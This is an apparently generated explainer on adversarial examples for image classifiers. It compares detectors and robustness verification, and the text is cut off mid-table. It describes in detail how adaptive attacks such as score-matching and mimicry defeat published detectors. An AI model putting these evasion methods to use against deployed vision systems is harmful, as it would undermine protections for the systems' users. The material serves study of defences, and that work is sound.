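# Detecting adversarial examples by their behaviour and certifying local robustness directly

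## Two different questions about a suspicious input

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to an ordinary one but for which a machine-learning model gives a different, wrong answer. In the usual illustration, someone slightly changes the pixel values in a photograph of a stop sign, and the model outputs "speed limit" although a person still sees a stop sign. The problem is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, traces it to attacks on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradient methods produce such inputs efficiently, for both simple linear models and neural networks.

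One family of defences tries to recognise altered inputs so that the system can refuse them. Robustness verification instead proves, for a single input, that no change below a stated size alters the model's answer. Knowing whether an input was altered is weak evidence about whether the model's answer is stable around it, and vice versa.

### Classifiers, distances and the boundary

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$. Its label is the class with the highest score:

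$$f(x) = \arg\max_i f_i(x)$$

Saying that two inputs are close requires a norm, which measures the size of the difference $\delta = x' - x$. Most of the literature uses one of these two:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. They can rank the same two changes in opposite order, so a claim of robustness has to include the norm. For example, in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both norms.

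Epsilon, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation that the defender assumes the attacker will make. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a common choice is 8/255 in L-infinity, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Given a natural input $x$, an adversarial example is an $x'$ with

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne f(x),$$

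where $p$ is 2 or infinity and the true class of $x'$ is still that of $x$. Nobody has a formula for the true class, so researchers try to secure that last condition by keeping epsilon small.

Two further definitions describe the model's behaviour around a point, and Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, give both. The boundary distance of $x$ is the distance to the nearest point that the model labels differently:

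$$d(x) = \min \{\, \|x' - x\|_p : f(x') \ne f(x) \,\}$$

The model is locally robust at $x$ with radius $r$ if its label does not change anywhere within that radius:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le r$$

This is equivalent to $d(x) > r$, except in the borderline case where $r$ equals the boundary distance. Neither definition mentions the true class, so a model can be locally robust at an input it misclassifies.

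For example, suppose a model takes a single number as input and labels it A below 0 and B from 0 upward. A natural input sits at −0.3, and the model correctly labels it A. An attacker moves it to 0.01, where the model labels it B although the true class is still A. The move has length 0.31 in both norms, since they are equal in one dimension, so 0.01 is an adversarial example whenever epsilon is at least 0.31. The boundary distance is 0.3 for the natural input and 0.01 for the adversarial one.

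An attack can move each point towards the boundary in steps of 0.01 until the label changes. From −0.3 it takes 30 steps, ending at 0, which counts as B. From 0.01 it takes 2, because the label is still B at 0 and changes only at −0.01. The number of steps is the input's attack cost, and some detectors reject inputs whose attack cost is low.

### How an attack searches

On a line there are only two directions to try. In an image the attacker has hundreds or thousands of pixels to adjust, and the gradient says how. It is the slope of the model's loss, a number that grows as the correct class loses ground, with respect to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), moves every pixel by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. It is quick but crude; *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016)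 points out that its purpose was speed and that it does not look for the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the true class and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within epsilon of its original value. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) explains that the repeated steps and random starting points make PGD much more effective than the single-step attack, especially against models trained to resist attack.

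PGD fixes the budget and looks for the worst error within it. *AttackBench* (2024) contrasts such attacks with minimum-norm attacks, which try to find the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. The size of that perturbation is an estimate of the distance to the boundary. Because any adversarial example the attack finds is at least as far away as the nearest one, the estimate is an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

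Both kinds are heuristic attacks, which follow the slope and can stop in the wrong place. An exact attack finds the nearest adversarial example or proves that none lies within the radius. This difference matters for every method built on attacks. When a heuristic attack succeeds, it proves that an adversarial example exists by producing a point with a different label, but one may still exist when the attack fails.

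Heuristic attacks such as PGD can miss adversarial examples that an exact search finds. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared the two on small networks for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. On one network, with an L-infinity epsilon of 0.4, the error rate under PGD was 39.22%, while the exact figure was 48.98%. PGD therefore missed an adversarial example within epsilon for nearly a tenth of the test images. Misses were far more likely when the nearest adversarial example lay just within epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.1, the gap was under one percentage point on most networks.

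Attacks overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example only slightly on average, but sometimes by a lot. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared a strong minimum-norm attack with provably nearest examples on a network of fewer than 100 hidden neurons. In L-infinity, the attack's examples were on average within about 12% of the optimum, but in many instances the true nearest example had 30% or 40% less distortion because the gradient had led the search into a local minimum. Taking the best result from several attacks reduces the error. With seven heuristic methods, Marro and Lombardi overestimated the boundary distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. Their networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, because exact solvers become much slower as networks grow. Nobody has exact distances for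 large models, so it is unknown whether the attacks are as accurate on them.

### Rejecting inputs and keeping score

A detector is a defence with one extra output, rejection, written ⊥. Typically it computes a suspicion score and rejects any input that scores above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of natural inputs it rejects, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two detectors trained on known adversarial examples and found that on CIFAR-10 a detection rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%.

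AUROC summarizes the trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random natural input, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

A detector with a good AUROC can still be unusable, because most inputs in practice are natural. Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of those at a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, it rejects 90 adversarial ones and 4,995 natural ones, so fewer than 2% of its rejections are correct. Recent work therefore tends to fix the false positive rate first. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold on clean images to target a 2% false positive rate,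 and *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

A stricter measure judges classifier and detector together. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a defence $g$ as successful on a natural input $x$ with true class $y$ only if

$$g(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad g(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

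Robust accuracy with detection is the share of natural inputs that pass. A defence may reject a perturbed input, but rejecting the natural input counts as an error, so a defence cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

Detection figures also depend on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner separate three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and targets only the model. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector itself. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and can search for inputs that defeat both the model and the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence to defeat the model and the defence together.

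*Learning to Verify* (2026) reports results for a detector under PGD attacks aimed at the detector itself, with and without training against such attacks. Omitting that training lowered the AUROC from 81.66% to 0.98% and raised the share of attacks that got past the detector from 53.80% to 99.80%. An AUROC near zero is worse than guessing, because it means the detector almost always rated attacked inputs as less suspicious than natural ones.

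### History and stability

Whether someone tampered with an input is a question about its history. Carlini and Wagner define a natural input by its history, as one that was "benignly created", and the NIST glossary calls an adversarial example a "modified testing sample". We cannot always answer the question from the pixels alone, because the same array of numbers could come from a camera or an attack. A detector can instead use a proxy property, a measurable feature that its designers assume tampered inputs have and natural ones lack.

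Whether a model's label stays constant around an input is a mathematical fact determined by the model, the input, a norm and a radius, regardless of how the input was produced. Methods exist for proving it. The answer may change if the model changes, even if the input stays the same. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed. All reached about 99.4% accuracy. They then tried to prove local robustness at the same 100 test digits for each network. At a radius of 0.007, the proof succeeded for 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks.

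Each question has two possible answers, and all four combinations occur. On the line, we keep epsilon at 0.31 and add a second natural input at −0.02, close to the boundary. An attacker starting there can reach 0.29. We assume the true class is A at all four points.

| Point | History | Model's label | Boundary distance | Steps to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | natural | A | 0.3 | 30 |
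| −0.02 | natural | A | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.01 | tampered, from −0.3 | B | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.29 | tampered, from −0.02 | B | 0.29 | 30 |

The inputs fall into pairs, each with one natural and one tampered input that take the same number of steps to attack. A rule based only on the number of steps cannot distinguish the two.

Natural inputs near a decision boundary are easy to find. For example, a hastily written 4 could pass for a 9 without any attacker altering it. The digits that Le and Cao could not certify are consistent with this, but we cannot tell from them how common such inputs are, because some may have failed only because the verifier reached its five-minute limit.

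Tampered inputs deep inside the wrong class take only a change of setting in an existing attack. The one that Carlini and Wagner use minimises $\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$, where $c$ balances the two terms and

$$\ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\big).$$

Here $t$ is the class the attacker wants. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term stops falling once the score for $t$ equals the highest score among the other classes, so the attack stops just across the decision boundary. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack continues until the score for $t$ exceeds the others by at least $\kappa$, which generally moves the input further past the boundary.

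Attacks sometimes push examples well past the decision boundary even when they aren't designed to. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) estimated boundary distances for 100 CIFAR-10 images using CLEVER, which works from sampled gradients. Natural images averaged 0.385. Examples from the minimum-norm attack averaged 0.0005, practically on the boundary, but those from the single-step fast gradient method averaged 0.274, with a confidence interval that overlaps widely with that of the natural images. On MNIST, the fast gradient method's examples were far closer to the boundary than natural digits, at 0.109 against 3.557. Even so, Zhao and colleagues use robustness measurements to answer the first question, whether an input is "benign or adversarial".

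If the model is locally robust at an input with radius epsilon, the input is not an adversarial example. An adversarial example lies within epsilon of its natural original, which the model labels differently, so the model cannot be locally robust there, however far past the decision boundary the attacker has moved the input. But a lack of local robustness does not show that an input was tampered with. With a radius of 0.31, the model lacks local robustness at all four points on the line, including the two that nobody touched.

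## Detectors that look for statistical traces of an attack

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers published many detectors that relied on a proxy property, one that differed measurably between natural inputs and adversarial examples from existing attacks. The detectors rejected any input whose value for that property fell in the range typical of adversarial examples.

### The inference and its missing premise

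Call the property Q. The reasoning goes:

1. Adversarial examples made by known attacks have Q.
2. Natural inputs rarely have Q.
3. Therefore an input with Q is probably adversarial.
4. Therefore an input without Q is safe to classify.

Researchers can establish both premises experimentally by running the attacks, collecting natural inputs and counting how many inputs of each kind have Q. These counts are relevant evidence about whether an input with Q is adversarial, but the probability also depends on how common attacks are.

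The claim that an input without Q is safe doesn't follow. It needs a further premise, that every adversarial example an attacker could make has Q. Let $s$ be the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ its threshold for rejection. A test against a known attack $A$ estimates a frequency across natural inputs:

$$\Pr_x\big[\,s(A(x)) > \tau\,\big]$$

For a correctly classified natural input $x$, safety instead requires

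$$s(x') > \tau \;\text{ for every adversarial example } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

From a set of adversarial examples that may be vast, an attack returns one, chosen by a criterion such as the smallest perturbation or the highest loss. Q may be a side effect of that criterion, and if so, an attacker who knows about Q can look for an example without it. A detector can therefore catch 99% of the examples from a known attack even if every natural input has an undetected adversarial example nearby. Testing ten more attacks doesn't rule this out, because it samples only ten more examples from each set.

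The inference would hold if every perturbed input that a model misclassified had to have Q. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) argue in *Are Odds Really Odd?* that several proposed detectors rely on properties that are not tied to classification in this way. A model can classify natural inputs well even if they lack these properties, so an attacker can imitate the properties and still get an input misclassified.

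### Density and uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from an assumption about geometry. Natural images are thought to fill only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and they assumed that adversarial perturbations push an image off it. To estimate how far off an input lies, they took its activations $\phi(x)$ in the network's last hidden layer and compared them with those of the training inputs $X_t$ from the class $t$ that the model predicts:

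$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\big(-\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2 / \sigma^2\big)$$

Training inputs closer to the test input contribute more, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the contribution fades with distance. The total is called the kernel density. A low density means that few training examples of the predicted class have internal representations in the network similar to that of the test input.

They also measured uncertainty using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network. They ran each input through the network 50 times with different units off and computed the variance of the outputs, expecting it to be higher for adversarial examples. A simple classifier combining density and uncertainty reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10 across the attacks they tried.

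In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, the direction of the supposed trace depended on when the attack stopped. When an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method stopped as soon as the label changed, 83.4% of the adversarial examples had higher uncertainty than their originals. When it continued for a fixed number of steps, well past the boundary, only 4.0% did.

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) trained a detector on dropout uncertainty using examples from the single-step attack, then tested it on the iterated attack that continues past the boundary. The detector's AUROC was 2.65%, compared with 97.32% for one trained on the continued attack. The two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as we would expect if the second detector had learned to treat low uncertainty, rather than high, as suspicious.

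### Ten detectors retested

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten schemes from the first seven papers that proposed detectors, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 where they applied. They used a strong minimum-norm L2 attack, whereas several of the designers had relied on weaker attacks. The table gives their main results. Distortion is the mean L2 distance from the original image. On an undefended MNIST model, it was 2.05.

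| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Detects 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds, distortion 2.26 |
| Separate network reading the pixels | 98% accuracy on MNIST | Always succeeds, distortion 2.31 |
| Separate network reading hidden layers | Detects 81% at 28% false positives on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds with 34% more distortion |
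| Principal components of the pixels | Works on MNIST, no difference on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by changing only the leading components |
| Classifier limited to leading components | – | Succeeds more easily than against an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | First stage detects 62% at 37% false positives on MNIST | Not needed |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Finds no difference | Not needed |
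| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, distortion 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Detects 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distortion 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring the image | Corrects 80% of low-confidence examples on MNIST | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

Several detectors failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. The kernel density detector assumes that an adversarial example has a lower density than its original, but on CIFAR-10 it had a higher density 80% of the time. The network that takes hidden-layer activations as input detected 99% of examples from simple attacks but was impractical against a stronger attack.

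The result for principal components shows that a real statistical difference can come from the dataset rather than from a general property of adversarial examples. Principal components are the directions along which a set of images varies, ordered from most variation to least. Adversarial MNIST digits had much larger values on the last components than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border around MNIST digits, where pixels are almost always exactly zero and attacks change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

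Attackers didn't need access to the trained detector either. Adversarial examples built on a copy of the extra-class scheme, trained with separate data, succeeded against the original 98% of the time.

Of the ten detectors, dropout uncertainty resisted evasion best, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one that was not completely broken. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took about five times as much distortion. The altered images still looked identical to the originals, but a fivefold increase could matter where epsilon is very small. Carlini and Wagner concluded overall that there are "no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images". This conclusion covers only the properties people had tried by 2017 and doesn't prove that no such property exists.

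### More traces, same premise

Other detectors from this period looked for different traces. Ma and colleagues proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around a point. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it; on a flat sheet it quadruples the number. The growth rate therefore reveals the dimension, and they estimated it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest training examples:

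$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

If most neighbours are nearly as far away as the $k$-th, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. An attack can alter every pixel freely, so they expected adversarial examples to leave the low-dimensional surface of natural data and have higher estimates. They computed the estimate at every layer of the network and trained a classifier on the results. Against a minimum-norm attack on CIFAR-10, the classifier reached an AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 93.8% for density and uncertainty combined.

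They also tried to evade a single-layer version of the detector by adding the dimensionality estimate to the attack's objective. The attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images, but it was heuristic, so it could have missed adversarial examples that evade the detector. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found the measure ineffective against examples crafted on a different network, which requires no knowledge of the detector.

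Feature squeezing, from Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compares the model's output on an image with its output on simplified copies. One copy might have fewer brightness levels per pixel and another might be smoothed. These changes leave the content intact, so a natural image should get nearly the same class probabilities each time. As Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, describe it, the score is the largest total change in the probabilities:

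$$s(x) = \max_j \|p(x) - p(q_j(x))\|_1$$

Here $p$ gives the class probabilities, $q_j$ is the $j$-th simplification, and the norm adds up the absolute differences. At a false positive rate of around 5%, Xu and colleagues detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. None of the eleven attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Xu and colleagues said they could not guarantee the result against an attacker who adapts to it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks evaded the detector at stronger settings, with little visible distortion.

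Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, changed the model rather than the input. They made hundreds of slightly altered copies, for example by inverting the activation of a few neurons, and kept those with at least 90% of the original accuracy. The score is the share of copies that label the input differently from the original model. The detector keeps drawing copies until a statistical test can decide whether the share is above a threshold. With inverted neurons, it detected 96.4% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, using an average of 74 and 86 copies respectively.

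They argued that this happens because most examples from existing attacks lie close to the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary changes their label. But unaltered images can lie there too. At the lowest mutation rate on CIFAR-10, correctly classified natural images changed label in 2.2% of mutated copies, minimum-norm adversarial examples in 19.8%, and misclassified natural images in 18.0%. Wang and colleagues count misclassified natural images as adversarial, which makes sense if the aim is to catch errors, but the score gives little indication of whether anyone altered them.

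Not all attacks stop near the decision boundary. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) estimated that, on CIFAR-10, examples made by PGD were an average L2 distance of 0.37 from the boundary, compared with 0.27 for natural images.

### The noise test and how it failed

Since distance to the boundary could not separate adversarial images from natural ones, Roth and colleagues looked at how the model's scores change when random noise is added to the image. They conjectured that common attacks produce perturbations that work only in a narrow range of directions. If so, adding noise should partly undo the attack and move the scores back towards the true class, while noise on a natural image should not move them towards any particular class.

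Let $a$ be the predicted class, $b$ another class and $\eta$ random noise. Leaving out a standardisation step, the test computes how much $b$ gains on $a$ when noise is added:

$$g_b(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[f_b(x+\eta) - f_a(x+\eta)\big] + \big(f_a(x) - f_b(x)\big)$$

The test rejects the input if the gain exceeds a threshold for any class $b$. On a large CIFAR-10 network, it detected 99.1% of PGD examples and rejected only 0.2% of natural images. Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the noise by averaging the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at every step. The test still detected 71.4% of these examples, with 4.5% false positives. They concluded that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector", although their conjecture had concerned only common attacks.

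Two groups independently broke the test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined the formula's two terms separately. One term, the expectation, is large when noise often makes the model switch to $b$, which happens for minimum-norm examples just across the boundary. The other term is the model's original lead for $a$ over $b$, and PGD makes it abnormally large.

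For example, suppose a typical natural image has a lead of 3, which noise reduces to 2.5, so the gain is 0.5. A PGD example might have a lead of 40 that falls to 25. Noise doesn't change its label, but the gain is 15, so the test rejects it. Averaging over noisy copies makes the label more stable under noise but doesn't reduce the lead to a normal size, so the earlier attack was still easy to detect.

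Tramèr and colleagues therefore changed what the attack aims for. They picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and searched within epsilon for an $x'$ that minimises

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the full list of class scores. The result has the wrong label and a natural-looking lead. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detection rate fell to 17%. When they also averaged this new objective over noise, it fell to 0%.

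Hosseini and colleagues used average scores instead of a single image. For each class, they recorded the mean scores of natural images with and without noise, then made adversarial examples that matched both. They tested this mimicry attack on a different CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. At one noise level and a 5% false positive rate, the test detected 99.9% of examples from an ordinary attack, 48.8% from an attack that averaged over noise, and 2.2% from the mimicry attack.

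They then trained a small neural network on the same scores to see if it would make a better detector. It improved on the original test but detected only 1.6% of mimicry examples. Training it on mimicry examples raised that to 62.7%, but detection dropped to 1.7% when they attacked the new detector directly. They repeated the cycle of attack and retraining 25 times. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry examples but only 2.9% of those made to evade it, which was below its 5% false positive rate on natural images.

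Tramèr and colleagues thought score matching would probably fail against adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from correctly labelled adversarial examples, because it is hard to give a perturbed image the scores of another class on such models.

### A detector trained against its own attackers

*Learning to Verify* describes a recent detector that relies on this kind of training. It keeps the original classifier fixed and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack looks for images that fool the classifier and stop the verifier from predicting the true class. The attack is rewarded for matching an activation signature, a pattern of internal activity typical of genuine members of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give these images their original label.

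In use, the signatures play no part. The suspicion score is

$$s(x) = 1 - p_v(f(x) \mid x),$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. The detector rejects the input if the score is above a threshold for that class, set so that about 5% of natural inputs exceed it.

The main tests used four attacks, each assuming an attacker with full knowledge of both networks. The first three had an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. The first was PGD, which was also used in training the verifier, and the second was APGD, a stronger variant. The third took examples from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and used PGD to refine them against the detector. The fourth was a Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3.0. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers,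 and STL-10 contains larger photographs of objects.

| Dataset | PGD | APGD | AutoAttack, refined | Carlini–Wagner, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The verifier is a real improvement on four simpler detectors based on the classifier's confidence or internal features, which let through 97% to 100% of attacks when PGD targeted them directly. Still, more than half of the successful L-infinity attacks got past the verifier. The similar results for the three methods offer limited reassurance, since all three are closely related to PGD.

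The L2 and L-infinity results are not directly comparable because the attack budgets are not equivalent. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.74. The L2 attacker could therefore move an image further in L2 distance than any L-infinity attacker in the test, which may explain part of the jump to 95.6%. The detector still offers almost no protection against the L2 attacker on CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

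The activation signatures are the part of the method most like older trace-based detectors, and they didn't improve detection. Removing them reduced the share of PGD attacks that got past the detector on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%, but also made the verifier less accurate on natural images. Most of the benefit came from training the verifier to recover the true class under attack. This training makes the verifier itself a partly robust classifier, which fits with the theoretical result that a strong enough detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

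## Attacking the input and rejecting it when the attack is easy

Attack as Defense, the detector by Zhao and colleagues, runs an attack on every input and rejects the input if the attack succeeds too quickly. It leaves the model unchanged and uses freely available attack software. Its proxy property is low robustness, because Zhao and colleagues assume that the model's label is easier to change at an adversarial example than at a natural input.

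### Why altered inputs might be easier to attack

Training lowers the model's loss on natural examples over many passes through the data, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this leaves natural inputs relatively far from the decision boundary. Attackers usually want a change too small to see. An attack that minimises distortion stops soon after the label changes, leaving the adversarial example just past the boundary.

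As evidence, they compared average CLEVER estimates for natural images and for adversarial versions made with four attacks: FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack. FGSM is the single-step fast gradient sign method. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random starting point. JSMA changes one pixel at a time, choosing the pixel that does most to favour a target class.

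| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.557 | 0.385 |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The gap varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average for natural images was 770 times that of the Carlini–Wagner examples but only 1.4 times that of the FGSM examples.

Adversarial examples are fragile mainly to perturbations toward their original class. Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance to the class with the lowest predicted probability on CIFAR-10. It averaged 0.104 for Carlini–Wagner examples and 0.483 for natural images, a ratio of less than five.

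*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence against the claim about training. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the distance from images to the boundary while networks were learning. They estimated it with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and steps towards it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the average distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined over the rest of the 40 passes. It fell for both training and test images, even while the error rate was still improving. Mickisch and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. Adversarial training largely prevented the decline, and on MNIST it left the average distance nearly twice as large as standard training did.

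DeepFool gives only an upper bound on each distance, so these trends could partly reflect changes in how well the attack works. If the trends are real, the boundary moves closer to natural inputs during most of standard training. The detector can still work because it only needs natural inputs to end up farther from the boundary than adversarial examples, but training a model for longer could narrow that gap.

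Mickisch and colleagues also found that natural images the model misclassified were much closer to the boundary than those it classified correctly. Many of the detector's false positives are therefore probably images the model misclassified.

### Why they counted steps

Zhao and colleagues thought that measuring robustness directly was too slow. On a single GTX 1080 graphics card, one CLEVER estimate took about 450 seconds for an MNIST image and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. Limiting the estimate to one target class reduced these times to 50 and 128 seconds. CLEVER only approximates robustness statistically, and they said that methods for proving robustness did not scale to large models.

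In *Attack as Detection*, an extended version of their work published in March 2024, Zhao, Chen and colleagues reported how long formal verification takes. Exact solvers often needed several hours to check one property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six layers of 300 neurons. α-β-CROWN, which won the 2022 verification competition, took more than 100 seconds on average to check one robustness property of a four-layer convolutional network with 100,000 neurons on CIFAR-10 images.

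Their objection to verification was therefore practical. They describe their detector as generic and say another efficient measure of robustness could replace attack cost.

Attack cost is cheaper because the attack can stop as soon as the label changes. If $x_t$ is the point that an attack reaches after $t$ steps from $x$, the cost is

$$c(x) = \min\{\, t : f(x_t) \ne f(x) \,\}.$$

For BIM, there is a simple relationship between this number and the boundary distance. Each step changes any pixel by at most $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps the L-infinity distance from $x$ is at most $t\alpha$. If the label has changed by then, the boundary can be no farther away than that:

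$$d(x) \le \alpha \, c(x)$$

The boundary is therefore close whenever the attack is easy, but it may also be close when the attack is hard, because a heuristic attack can take an indirect route or get stuck. This matters because the detector accepts inputs that are hard to attack. To show that difficulty and distance usually increase together, Zhao and colleagues compared the running time of JSMA with CLEVER estimates for 100 images from each dataset, and found that less robust images generally took less time to attack.

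Of eight attacks tried on natural and adversarial MNIST digits, not all were useful for telling the two apart. FGSM always takes one step, whichever kind of digit it attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches repeatedly for the best balance between distortion and misclassification, and its running time did not reliably separate the two kinds. A local search attack failed too often to be useful.

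They kept four attacks: BIM in L-infinity, BIM in L2, JSMA and the boundary attack. The boundary attack uses only the model's labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the input being tested, so they counted the steps until the two were sufficiently similar. For BIM, they raised the limit from 10 steps to 500 so that attacks on natural inputs had enough room to take more steps than attacks on adversarial ones. They counted steps rather than seconds because running time depends on the hardware.

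### From step counts to a decision

Zhao and colleagues tested two decision rules. The nearest-neighbour rule requires the defender to attack 1,000 natural inputs and 1,000 adversarial examples in advance and record the effort each attack took. When a new input arrives, the detector attacks it, finds the 100 recorded examples that took the most similar effort, and rejects the input if most of them are adversarial.

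The z-score rule uses natural inputs alone. The defender computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their costs, after transforming the costs if they do not roughly follow a normal distribution. The detector then rejects an input if

$$z(x) = \frac{c(x) - \mu}{\sigma} < h.$$

With $h = -1.28$, the test should reject about 10% of natural inputs. For example, suppose natural inputs take 100 steps to attack on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The threshold is then about 62 steps. The test rejects an input that takes 40 steps, which has a z-score of −2, and accepts one that takes 80, which has a z-score of −0.67.

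Either rule can combine several attacks. The nearest-neighbour ensemble uses the difficulty of each of the four attacks as one coordinate of a point, and compares these points instead of single numbers. In the z-score ensemble, each attack has one vote, and the defender chooses how many votes an input needs to be accepted. On MNIST, when one vote out of four was enough, the z-score ensemble accepted 97.2% of natural digits and rejected 88.4% of adversarial ones. When all four votes were required, it accepted 77.5% and rejected 99.6%, respectively.

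### How well it detects existing attacks

The main results assume an attacker who does not know about the detector, although Zhao and colleagues also tested some attacks designed to evade it. They used models from earlier detection work to compare the methods directly. The table gives the AUROC when the detector uses BIM to measure how easy each input is to attack. The columns show which attack made the adversarial examples, and a dash means the test did not include that attack. The row for the wide residual network comes from the extended version.

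| Model and its test accuracy | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
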